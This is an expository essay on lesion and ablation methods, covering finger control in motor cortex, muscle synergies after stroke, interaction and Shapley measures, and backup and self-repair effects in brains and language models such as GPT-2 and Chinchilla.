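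Xu and colleagues think the cortex separates movements by choosing different combinations of neurons. In their model, 512 cortical cells of 128 types lie mixed together, and each type has its own set of target muscles. Other neurons, not yet identified, select the cells for each movement. A slight gradient in the mixture would let a small lesion weaken the thumb and index finger more than the others, but no small lesion would paralyse just one finger. The Tokyo patient came near this limit, although his middle finger was weak as well.

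The effect of a single neuron also depends on which other neurons are active. Xu and colleagues describe one that excited four muscles while a monkey straightened its ring finger. When the monkey straightened its little finger, the neuron still fired strongly but had only a moderate effect on one muscle. This may be because each neuron supplies so little of the input to a muscle. In a rough calculation, a cortical neuron makes 200 of the five million connections to a pool of motoneurons, or 0.004%, so it matters only when other inputs have already brought the motoneurons close to firing. Losing such a neuron would affect different movements differently, just as removing a network unit that serves several functions can affect each function differently.

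Moving one finger requires control of the others. *Motor cortex control of a complex peripheral apparatus* (2004) explains that some muscles pull on several fingers at once because their tendons are joined or the muscle is only partly divided. Other muscles must contract to hold the remaining fingers still. A lesion could therefore impair a movement of the index finger by disrupting control of the muscles that hold the other fingers still, even if control of every muscle that moves the index finger is intact.

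### Single fingers in 100 patients

The best evidence for separate finger sites in people comes from brain stimulation during surgery. Roux and colleagues stimulated 608 sites on the precentral gyrus, the fold that contains the motor cortex, in patients who were awake for the removal of tumours and other lesions elsewhere. They counted a site only if at least two stimulations gave the same result, and found 248 positive sites, all but three of them on that gyrus. Stimulating some sites moved one finger alone, and half of these movements were of the thumb. The sites for different body parts followed a consistent order along the gyrus from patient to patient.

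The order was much less clear inside the hand area. Wrist sites tended to lie nearest the midline, followed by sites that moved all the fingers, then sites for single fingers, which had no clear order among themselves. Only three patients had separate sites for the thumb and at least one other finger, and only one of them had those sites in the order of the homunculus. Where one finger had several sites, some of these also moved other fingers. The hand area was more ordered than Schieber and Poliakov found in monkeys, but it did not have a separate patch for each finger.

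Roux and colleagues relied on what the surgical team saw and what the patients felt, without recording the electrical activity of the muscles. They acknowledge that weaker contractions elsewhere could have accompanied an apparently isolated movement. Cheney and colleagues make a similar point about monkeys, calling visible contractions "the tip of the iceberg". The surgeons in Roux's study also tested only the sites that mattered for the operation, so they rarely had a complete map of one patient's hand.

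The electrodes may also have missed the primary motor cortex of the hand. Xu and colleagues point out that in humans, at the level of the hand knob, it lies entirely inside the central sulcus. The exposed surface there belongs to the premotor cortex, a neighbouring area that also sends fibres to the spinal cord. Penfield had stimulated the wall of the sulcus in 15 patients and reported much the same responses as on the surface, but his comparison was too coarse to show how single fingers are arranged within the wall.

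### Half a second of current

Michael Graziano and his colleagues thought that earlier experimenters had seen only fragments of movement because they had stimulated the brain too briefly. Graziano's group stimulated the motor cortex of monkeys for half a second, about as long as the animals' natural arm and hand movements. The monkeys made coordinated movements of several joints. When some sites were stimulated, for example, the monkey closed its hand as if gripping something, moved the hand to its mouth and opened its mouth. The sites, which covered the primary motor cortex and the back of the premotor cortex, formed a rough map of the places the hand moved to.

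Cheney and colleagues share Phillips's worry that repeated pulses also excite distant neurons indirectly. In earlier comparisons, trains of pulses at many sites activated muscles that a single pulse either did not affect or inhibited. The electrode may therefore move the hand to the mouth by activating a wide network that includes the stimulated patch. Graziano's experiments support the claim that stimulating one point can make the motor system produce such movements better than they support the claim that one small patch contains them.

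The simple movements that Roux and colleagues evoked in people came from trains of stimulation lasting up to three seconds, and none resembled bringing food to the mouth. This counts against the idea that duration alone explains the difference. But the researchers stimulated the surface with larger electrodes, and once a site responded they usually didn't raise the current much further, so Walshe's objection to weak currents applies to their study too.

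### Regions between the foot, hand and mouth

Gordon and colleagues (2023), in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, found that other regions interrupt the series of body parts that the homunculus drawing shows as unbroken. They scanned people at rest and during tasks using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. An effector is a body part that carries out an action, such as the hand. The European Academy of Neurology's summary describes effector regions arranged in concentric zones, with areas between them that are not specific to any one movement. Gordon and colleagues think these areas help to plan actions of the whole body.

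Researchers have since matched these regions to small folds that bridge the central sulcus, using 9,000 scans of people at rest and recordings from operations in which surgeons stimulated the sulcus. The regions might also help to explain why Roux and colleagues found that few sites between the hand and face areas produced movement, although Roux's team suggests that it may simply have overlooked small contractions there. Scans show which regions are active together, but not which of them a movement needs. A lesion confined to one of these regions would test more directly what that region contributes.

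### How researchers extract muscle synergies

If the cortex can combine muscles in so many ways, the fixed groups might lie further down, in the brainstem or spinal cord. To look for such groups, researchers record the electrical activity of many muscles during natural movements and ask whether a few muscle synergies can account for it. In this analysis, a synergy is a list of fixed proportions, one number per muscle, and a movement is a changing mixture of synergies:

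activity of all muscles at time *t* = *c*₁(*t*) × synergy 1 + *c*₂(*t*) × synergy 2 + … + error

Each *c* is how strongly a synergy is active at that moment. In the invented example below, two synergies account for the activity of three muscles at three moments.

| Muscle | Synergy 1 | Synergy 2 | Moment 1: *c*₁ = 3, *c*₂ = 0 | Moment 2: *c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 1 | Moment 3: *c*₁ = 0, *c*₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
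| A | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The researchers start with only the last three columns. An algorithm called non-negative matrix factorisation searches for synergies and strengths whose product is as close as possible to the recordings. It allows no negative numbers because a muscle cannot contract by a negative amount.

The algorithm can't determine how many synergies to look for, and adding more always improves the fit. In *Stability of muscle synergies for voluntary actions after cortical stroke in humans*, Cheung, Piron and colleagues (2009) stopped adding synergies when another one improved the fit by less than 75% of the improvement expected by chance, which they estimated from randomly shuffled recordings. They also extracted the synergies from half of the recordings and tested them on the other half.

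### Synergies after a stroke

Cheung, Piron and colleagues used this method on eight patients with strokes in one frontal lobe. The patients performed seven movements with each arm, such as reaching past an obstacle, while the researchers recorded 12 to 16 muscles of the upper arm and shoulder. The affected arms moved more slowly and less freely, and their muscles were active in different patterns. Yet in seven of the eight patients, the synergies of the two arms were very similar. The patients' two arms shared 5.6 synergies on average, compared with 5.5 in six healthy people.

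The table shows how muscle activity can change while the synergies stay the same. If a stroke doubled the strength of synergy 2 at the second moment, the activity of muscles A, B and C would be 2, 3 and 6 instead of 2, 2 and 3. Two muscles would be abnormally active, although only one synergy's strength had changed. Cheung, Piron and colleagues concluded that networks in the spinal cord or brainstem hold the synergies, and that the cortex selects and combines them.

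Their conclusion goes somewhat beyond the lesion evidence. The strokes damaged different parts of the frontal lobe, and in some patients they destroyed little of the primary motor cortex, so the surviving cortex could have preserved the synergies. The recordings also left out the hand muscles, where Schieber's patients had their deficits. And the algorithm will find groups wherever muscles work together, even if only because reaching requires it. Stimulation experiments in animals do support the idea that the spinal cord groups muscles, however. Stimulating different points in the spinal cord of frogs, rats and cats produces different balances of muscle activity, and in frogs, stimulating two points together produces roughly the sum of the forces that each produces alone.

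The eighth patient had the most severely impaired arm and shared only three synergies between the arms. In *Muscle synergy patterns as physiological markers of motor cortical damage*, Cheung, Turolla and colleagues (2012) found that this patient was not an exception. They saw preserved synergies in some patients, merged ones in others and split ones in still others, depending on the severity of the impairment and the time since the stroke. According to *Cortex Integrity Relevance in Muscle Synergies in Severe Chronic Stroke*, the study had 21 mildly impaired patients, whose synergies were preserved, and 10 severely impaired ones. Neuroscience News' *Stroke Disrupts How Brain Controls Muscle Synergies* reports that merging occurred after severe strokes, and splitting in patients whose strokes were many years earlier.

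In the example, merging would leave a single synergy of 2, 2 and 3, so the patient could no longer use muscle A without muscle C. Splitting would break synergy 1 into separate pieces for A and B. But severe strokes do not always have these effects. *Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics* cites work by Roh and colleagues on severely impaired patients who pushed without moving the arm. Their synergies had changed but had not merged or split.

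The merged muscle groups may partly reflect the pathways that survive. Many patients with severe strokes cannot raise the arm at the shoulder without also bending the elbow, wrist and fingers. Xu and colleagues suggest that pathways from the brainstem take over after the cortex loses control, and that these pathways favour the muscles that bend the limb. If so, the abnormal grouping results from this compensation, and researchers can learn little from it about how the lost cortex had organised the muscles.

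Researchers at Newcastle University looked for such groupings in nine rhesus monkeys trained to reach for food. They made lesions in different parts of the motor cortex, and none produced an obvious abnormal synergy. In two of the monkeys, they had first destroyed the red nucleus, a midbrain structure with its own pathway to the spinal cord. This alone slowed reaching only slightly, but when they later damaged the motor cortex too, the two monkeys had worse deficits and recovered less than those with an intact red nucleus. This pathway is only vestigial in humans, which may partly explain why people recover from a motor cortex stroke less well than monkeys do.

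## The arithmetic of removing parts singly and together

Destroying the red nucleus did little harm to the Newcastle monkeys until they also lost part of the motor cortex. To describe such a result exactly, a researcher needs scores for four conditions: both structures intact, only the first missing, only the second missing, and both missing. The usual notation for these scores comes from game theory, where mathematicians used it to work out how cooperating players should share their earnings.

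Let *S* be any set of units, and let *v*(*S*) be the score on some test when only the units in *S* work. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) applied this notation to yeast with missing genes and to worms with neurons killed by a laser. The single-knockout score of unit *i* is the deficit *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*), where *N* is the full set of units. The score with no units working, *v*(none), need not be zero; for example, guessing earns 25% on a test with four choices per question.

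### Four kinds of pair

With two units, A and B, there are four scores to measure. The table gives these scores for four simple relations, followed by the deficits an experimenter would see.

| Relation | *v*(none) | *v*(A) | *v*(B) | *v*(AB) | Deficit without A | Deficit without B | Deficit without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Joint necessity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
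| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposition | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Single-knockout scores add up to the deficit from removing everything only when the units are independent, so in other cases they don't divide the credit for performance among the units. For two units with a total deficit of 1, the scores add up to 2 if both units are necessary and to 0 if either unit can do the job alone.

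In opposition, removing A does harm only while B is present, so removing both restores performance. This happens when A's only function is to suppress B. Opposition also explains why cutting one neuron's connection to itself in the Space Invaders network did more harm than silencing the whole neuron. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that this neuron produces the command to do nothing. One input excites the neuron, and its connection to itself damps it. Without the damping, the network does nothing too often and its score collapses. When they cut the exciting input as well, the score recovered. Neurologists call a similar recovery after a second brain lesion the Sprague effect.

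### Why "synergy" misleads

The interaction between two units is

interaction = *v*(AB) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(none)

It is 0 for independence, +1 for joint necessity, −1 for backup and +1 for opposition. Experimenters often calculate something that looks equivalent, the joint damage minus the sum of the single damages:

[*v*(AB) − *v*(none)] − [*v*(AB) − *v*(B)] − [*v*(AB) − *v*(A)] = −*v*(AB) + *v*(A) + *v*(B) − *v*(none)

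This is the interaction with its sign reversed. So when units contribute more together than separately, removing them together does less damage than the separate removals combined, because the first removal already destroys their joint contribution.

Kaufman and colleagues call a positive interaction synergistic and a negative one a sign of redundancy. Fakhar and Hilgetag use the same signs, with the terms "net-synergy" and "net-redundancy". Other researchers define synergy from the damage and so use the opposite sign. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) ablated attention heads and selected neurons in language models trained to answer medical questions. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, ablating the heads caused damage of 5.557, ablating the neurons caused 2.071, and ablating both caused 5.822. The joint damage is 1.806 less than the sum, so they report a synergy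 of −1.806 and interpret it as redundancy between heads and neurons. Kaufman's formula gives +1.806 for the same measurements, which indicates synergy. If the heads and neurons had mainly backed each other up, the joint damage would have been larger than the sum.

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the word "redundancy" in the same way. In a network that recognises the sprays of particles left by top quarks, they take less-than-additive damage as a sign that when they mask one head, "the other partially compensates". But compensation would make each single removal look mild and the joint removal worse than the sum. Less-than-additive damage means that removing the second unit does less harm once the first is gone, but the intact network may still be unable to work without that second unit.

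Even when researchers agree on a sign convention, the interaction score alone does not identify how two parts are related. Joint necessity and opposition both give +1, and the pair with the strongest net-synergy in the Space Invaders network was the opposing pair. The scores from removing each part alone distinguish the two relations, so a researcher should report all four scores.

### Removing from a full system and adding to an empty one

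A single-knockout score measures what a unit adds when everything else works. An experimenter can also start with nothing working and measure what the unit adds alone, *v*(A) − *v*(none). Under joint necessity, removing A lowers *v* by 1, and adding it alone leaves *v* unchanged. Under backup, removing A leaves *v* unchanged, and adding it alone raises *v* by 1. If A contributes independently, *v* changes by ½ in both tests.

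Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this contrast to sort the connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to supply the name "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to Mary. In the first search, they ran the model on the original sentence and replaced the signal in one connection at a time with the signal from a sentence with a different name. In the second, they ran the altered sentence and restored the original signals one at a time. They classified connections that mattered only in the first search as AND (joint necessity), those that mattered only in the second as OR (backup), and those that mattered in both as ADDER (independent contributions).

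They then removed either one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections changed it much more than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this result is partly built in, because they had chosen the OR connections for making no difference when removed alone. The other two comparisons are better evidence, since the sorting did not involve removing pairs. But the labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the first search keeps many more than the second, some independent connections are labelled AND.

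### How the choice of score changes the relation

The same two units can appear independent on one score and look like backups for each other on another. Suppose a model gives a certain answer whenever that answer's margin over its nearest rival is positive. The margin is −1 with neither A nor B, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. Each unit adds 2 whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is 0. If the model is instead scored 1 for giving the answer and 0 for not giving it, the four scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1, the same pattern as in backup.

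*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a case of this kind in models that answer questions about pictures. In Qwen-VL 7B, a group of 21 attention heads pushes answers toward what the model learned in training and away from what the picture shows. Of the answers that changed when the researchers ablated the whole group, 85.5% did not change when they ablated any one head alone. In a smaller model, PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Ablating individual heads did lower the margin, by 0.2 to 1.7 points across the models tested. An experimenter who recorded only the final answers in Qwen-VL would conclude that most of these heads were redundant, although many small contributions could together produce the same result.

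### The Shapley value

To calculate a unit's Shapley value, an experimenter adds the units to an empty system one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score rises when that unit joins:

Shapley value of *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(units before *i*, together with *i*) − *v*(units before *i*)]

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed in the 1950s that this is the only way of dividing up the score that satisfies four axioms:

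- **Efficiency:** the values of all units add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(none).
- **Symmetry:** two units that make the same difference to every combination have the same value.
- **Null player:** a unit that never changes the score has a value of zero.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two test scores, each unit's value is the sum of its values on the two tests.

Fakhar and Hilgetag list the first of these under the name "additivity", which can confuse readers who know the game theory.

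In the next example, a system of three units works only if C is present with A or B. The score is 1 for AC, BC and ABC, and 0 for every other combination. Removing A or B alone does no harm, because the other is enough with C, but removing C stops the system. The single-knockout scores for A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 1, which wrongly suggests that A and B do nothing. The Shapley values come from the six orders below.

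| Order of adding | Rise from A | Rise from B | Rise from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Kaufman and colleagues found a similar arrangement among the genes that help yeast survive ultraviolet light. They summarised the survival of different mutants, relative to normal yeast, in a formula where each gene's name stands for 1 if the gene works and 0 if it is missing:

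survival = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

RAD18 has the role of C, since nothing works without it. A gene's single-knockout score is the sum of the terms in the formula that contain it, and its Shapley value is the same sum after each term is divided by the number of genes in it.

| Gene | Survival lost without it | Shapley value |
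|---|---|---|
| RAD18 | 100% | 42.5% |
| REV3 | 61% | 24.7% |
| RAD24 | 47% | 18.5% |
| ELG1 | 37% | 14.3% |
| Total | 245% | 100% |

The knockout scores add up to far more than 100% because every term in the formula depends on at least two genes, and the loss of a term is counted in full for each of them. The formula is an approximation that leaves out many small terms and a fifth gene, CTF18, which contributed only about 4%.

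### What an average still hides

Under joint necessity, a unit adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is ½. Under backup, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is also ½, as it is for independent units. Shapley values alone therefore cannot show whether losing one unit would be harmless, partly damaging or disastrous, so researchers need to report interactions too.

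With more than two units, the interaction between a pair depends on which other units are working. In the three-unit example, the interaction between A and B is −1 while C works and 0 once C is removed. The interaction between A and C is 0 while B works and +1 once B is removed. A researcher who tested A and C in an otherwise intact system would find their effects additive, even though A is useless without C. Kaufman and colleagues use a pairwise measure that averages over these situations, which gives −½ for A and B and +½ for A and C.

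A unit can also have a positive Shapley value even when the intact system doesn't need it. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) illustrate this in *MinShap* with three variables used to predict a target. The second is the first plus random noise, the third is the second plus more noise, and the target is the third plus noise. Once the third variable is known, the first two add no information about the target, yet the Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6.

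Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing the average over orders with the minimum, which gives 0, 0 and 1 here. The minimum identifies the unneeded variables only if a variable that adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to any larger set containing that set. Joint necessity violates this condition because A adds nothing to an empty system but is essential once B is present. The minimum would be 0 for both units of such a pair, so this method would class two indispensable units as redundant.

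### How many measurements a full table needs

Each unit can be present or absent, so a full table for *n* units has 2ⁿ scores. Three units need 8 and ten need 1,024. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which would need about 2 × 10⁴³.

Even in small biological systems, some combinations go unmeasured. Kaufman and colleagues had scores for 21 of the 32 combinations of five yeast genes, and for 31 of the 256 combinations of eight pairs of neurons that a worm uses to find its way towards chemicals. They predicted the missing scores with a statistical model. On measurements held back for testing, the model explained about 80% of the variation in the yeast and between 65% and 80% in the worms, depending on the chemical. Because a Shapley value averages many predictions, their errors partly cancel, more than they do in a claim about one particular combination.

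For larger systems, researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* for 256 blocks of a language model with 56 billion parameters. Researchers can also save work by testing only pairs. The heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but pairwise tests in an intact model would miss relations like the one between A and C.

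### Information in the units and damage from removing them

Researchers can calculate informational synergy from recordings of a working system, without removing anything. They measure information in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing the information that two units carry about a target into four parts, a method called partial information decomposition:

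information in A and B together = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

information in A alone = redundant + unique to A

information in B alone = redundant + unique to B

In the earlier example of synergy, the target is "yes" when exactly one of two random units is on, a rule called exclusive-or. Each unit alone carries 0 bits about the target, and the two together carry 1 bit. If no part of the information can be negative, the redundant and unique parts must all be 0, and the whole bit is synergistic. If A and B are instead both copies of the target, each alone carries 1 bit and the two together still carry only 1 bit, so the whole bit is redundant.

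Most cases are less clear because there are three equations and four unknowns, so researchers need a further rule for measuring redundancy. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and report no consensus. Some of the properties researchers want from such a measure contradict one another.

Subtracting the last two equations from the first gives synergy minus redundancy, whichever rule they choose. This is the same formula as the interaction, with information as the score. Williams and Beer objected to using the difference alone, because zero can mean that a pair has neither synergy nor redundancy, or equal amounts of both. Interactions in performance have the same weakness. If two units are backups for each other on half of a test's questions and are both needed on the other half, their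 overall interaction is zero.

The informational and performance measures agree when a network uses all the information its units carry. For the network that reports the exclusive-or answer, the interaction is 100 − 50 − 50 + 50, or +50 points. But the decomposition describes what an ideal observer could learn from the units, and the network may use less. Suppose two units each hold a copy of the answer and the later layers use only the first. Removing the first unit then eliminates the function, even though the information is entirely redundant. If the later layers do not use an exclusive-or pair, removing the pair does no damage, although its units are fully synergistic. Liardi and colleagues point out that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, in which case no statistical analysis of the recordings can distinguish them.

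With three or more units, the two notions can differ even if the network uses everything. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) describes information that any two of three units reveal but no single unit does. For example, let the target be 0, 1 or 2, and let *r* be a random number from the same range. One unit holds *r*, another holds the target plus *r*, and the third holds the target plus 2*r*, with both sums wrapping around to 0 after 2. Each unit alone looks random, but any two determine the target. The information is synergistic because no unit carries it alone, yet the system survives the loss of any one unit, as it would with a backup.

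Gutknecht and colleagues therefore measure redundancy and vulnerability separately. To calculate vulnerability, they add up the information about the target that is lost when each unit alone is missing, then divide by the information all the units carry together. This is the sum of the single-knockout scores, with information in place of performance. For three units, vulnerability is 3 if the target is their exclusive-or, 0 if they are copies, and 0 in the example with *r*.

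One experiment has compared the informational synergy of attention heads in language models with the effects of damaging them. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks the heads by how far synergy outweighs redundancy in their activity. Ablating heads from the top of the ranking down changed the model's output more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter also did more harm than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this as evidence that synergistic information collapses when disturbed, while redundant codes "degrade gracefully".

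The results show that the ranking helps predict which heads matter, but they do not show that the top heads depend on one another. Testing that would require comparing the damage from ablating heads together with the damage from ablating each one alone. Redundancy among the low-ranked heads does not by itself explain why they matter less. If those heads were one another's only backups for something the model needed, disturbing them all at once should have done serious harm. It did not, so either other heads held further copies of the information or the model made little use of it.

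## Backup parts that hide a function from single removals

When two units back each other up, an experimenter who removes them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Neurologists encountered this problem in patients with amnesia. Language model researchers have encountered it repeatedly since 2022, and they can measure how the rest of a model responds to the removal.

### Two patients who lost their memory

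In 1958 Penfield and Milner described two men who could no longer form lasting memories after surgery for epilepsy. Penfield had removed part of each man's left temporal lobe, including much of the hippocampus, a curved structure on the inner side of the lobe. He had done similar operations on many other patients without causing such a loss. One of the men, known as P.B., had two operations five years apart. In the first, Penfield removed the front of the lobe but left the hippocampus, and P.B. could still form lasting memories. He lost that ability after the second, when Penfield removed the hippocampus and the tissue around it.

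Penfield and Milner inferred that both men already had damage to the right hippocampus, so each operation had removed the only working hippocampus and left the patient with none.

This explanation relied on damage that nobody had seen. P.B. died in 1964, and ten years later Penfield and the pathologist Gordon Mathieson published the autopsy. The right hippocampus was shrunken, and the damage was much older than the surgery. Independent evidence came from a patient known as H.M., who developed the same kind of amnesia after the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes in 1953.

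Each hippocampus is only a partial backup for the other. Milner found that patients who had lost tissue from the left temporal lobe tended to have trouble remembering words, while those who had lost it from the right had trouble with faces and patterns. A single removal therefore causes a deficit, but everyday conversation may not reveal it. Milner and her colleagues also began to test memory before surgery by injecting an anaesthetic into the artery that supplies one hemisphere, which suppressed that hemisphere for a few minutes. If the patient could not remember things shown during that time, the other hemisphere probably could not support memory alone, and the operation was dangerous.

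### Escape neurons in zebrafish

In animals, experimenters can kill the suspected backups. Liu and Fetcho (1999) did this with a laser in zebrafish larvae, which bend sharply and swim away when touched. Each side of the larva's hindbrain has a large neuron called the Mauthner cell and two similar neurons in the segments behind it. Killing all three eliminated the fast, powerful escapes from touches on both the head and the tail. Killing only the Mauthner cell impaired escapes from touches on the tail but not on the head.

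An experimenter who touched only the head would have concluded that the fish did not need its Mauthner cell. Earlier recordings help explain why the results differed between head and tail. A touch on the head activates all three neurons, while a touch on the tail activates mainly the Mauthner cell. The other two neurons are therefore active during escapes from a head touch even when the Mauthner cell is intact. Whether a neuron has a backup depends on the stimulus as well as the wiring.

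### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

The best-studied backups in a language model are in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how this model completes sentences like the earlier one about the store, which names Mary and John, mentions John again and breaks off after "gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Before computing probabilities, a model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over many such sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

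They traced the calculation backwards from the output. At each step they replaced the signal that one head sends to a later part with its signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and recorded how far the margin fell. In the order in which the model works, the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", some heads match the word with its first occurrence and write a signal that the name is a repeat. Other heads produce a similar signal by a longer route.
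2. At the final word, "to", four heads bring this signal over from the second "John". It makes later heads draw less information from "John".
3. Three name-mover heads, also working at "to", therefore take their information mainly from "Mary" and raise the logit of that name.
4. Two negative name-mover heads lower the logit of the same name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

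Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers by replacing their output with an average over sentences with unrelated names, which keeps the information that a name is due but not which name. The margin fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer. When the researchers repeated their search in the damaged model, they found other heads writing the answer, and labelled the eight strongest as backup name movers.

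Some of these eight heads were active in the intact model. Four behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names about equally, which would leave the margin between the names unchanged. The other two mostly copied "John".

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, later measured the joint effect. In their version of the test, removing the three name movers lowered a margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together, which is expected when units back each other up.

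Wang and colleagues also tested whether their 26-head circuit, the set of parts that together perform the task, was complete. With every other head replaced by its average, the circuit kept 87% of the margin. But a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads matched the intact model even more closely, so this test cannot detect a missing backup. They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and compared the results, since a complete circuit should lose as much as the model does. The two matched well when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for mismatches found sets where they differed by up to 3.09 logits, which showed that the circuit was incomplete even with the eight backups included.

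### Whether dropout creates backups

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout. This training technique switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one part. Gutknecht and colleagues tested dropout in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained ten networks in the ordinary way and others with one randomly chosen neuron of a five-neuron layer silenced during every training pass. Both kinds of network classified about 95% of new digits correctly.

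The researchers then silenced single neurons in the trained networks. Accuracy fell by between 2.8% and 16.9% on average in the ordinary networks, but by less than 0.3% in the layers trained with dropout. Dropout had also reduced vulnerability, their measure of the information lost when single units are missing, about a hundredfold. It had increased the information available from several individual neurons only moderately, and only in the first layer they studied, so the networks had not become robust simply by storing more copies of the answer in single neurons.

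In the ordinary networks, a neuron's vulnerability score predicted the damage from silencing it fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means identical orderings. The prediction is imperfect partly because the score is calculated as if the later layers made ideal use of the remaining neurons.

Dropout can therefore create backups, but they also arise without it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident and so favor robustness anyway.

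### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues gave Chinchilla the beginnings of 1,209 factual statements, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's addition to the residual stream contributes to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all the later layers respond. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the later layers have compensated for the other 0.3, which researchers call self-repair.

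When a layer in the middle of Chinchilla was removed, later layers compensated for about 70% of what was lost. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late blocks of neurons that normally lower the logit of the favoured answer also lowered it less.

In the second case, no part takes over the lost function. Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit and a later block responds by subtracting 7, for a net effect of 3. Without the head, the block has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by 3 rather than 10. The difference of 7 counts as repair under the definition above, even though the block has only stopped subtracting.

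In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several models and tested the models on ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, parts of the model after the removed head made up for some of the loss. This repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the later parts overcorrected, and the model did better without the head. In the neuron blocks, a few neurons often did much of the repair, but they were different neurons on different prompts.

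They also found that layer normalisation can repair some of the loss without help from any other head or neuron. Before a model calculates its logits, layer normalisation divides the final sum by a number proportional to the sum's size. Heads that support the same answer tend to add similar patterns, so removing one makes the sum smaller, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies what is left. Suppose the logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes the rescaling 2% stronger. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

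On average, this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. Rushing and Nanda also describe the 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity, and treat it as a rough indication. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Opposition that exists before the ablation

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked whether compensating units switch on only when another part fails or respond all the time. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict.

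Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these core neurons gradually. A dose of +1 is a neuron's normal activity, −1 is its activity for the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between, where the neuron favours neither verdict. At each dose they measured how much units further along contributed to the right verdict. A unit that switches on after a failure would contribute the same amount until the dose fell far enough, and then more. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

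contribution = own part + slope × dose

A unit with an own part of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 when the core signal is deleted and +4 when it is reversed. The slope is the same in all three cases, so the unit was already opposing the core neurons in the intact model, and this opposition hid the support it gave by itself. An experimenter who only deletes the signal sees the contribution rise from −2 to +1 and may mistake this for a backup switching on.

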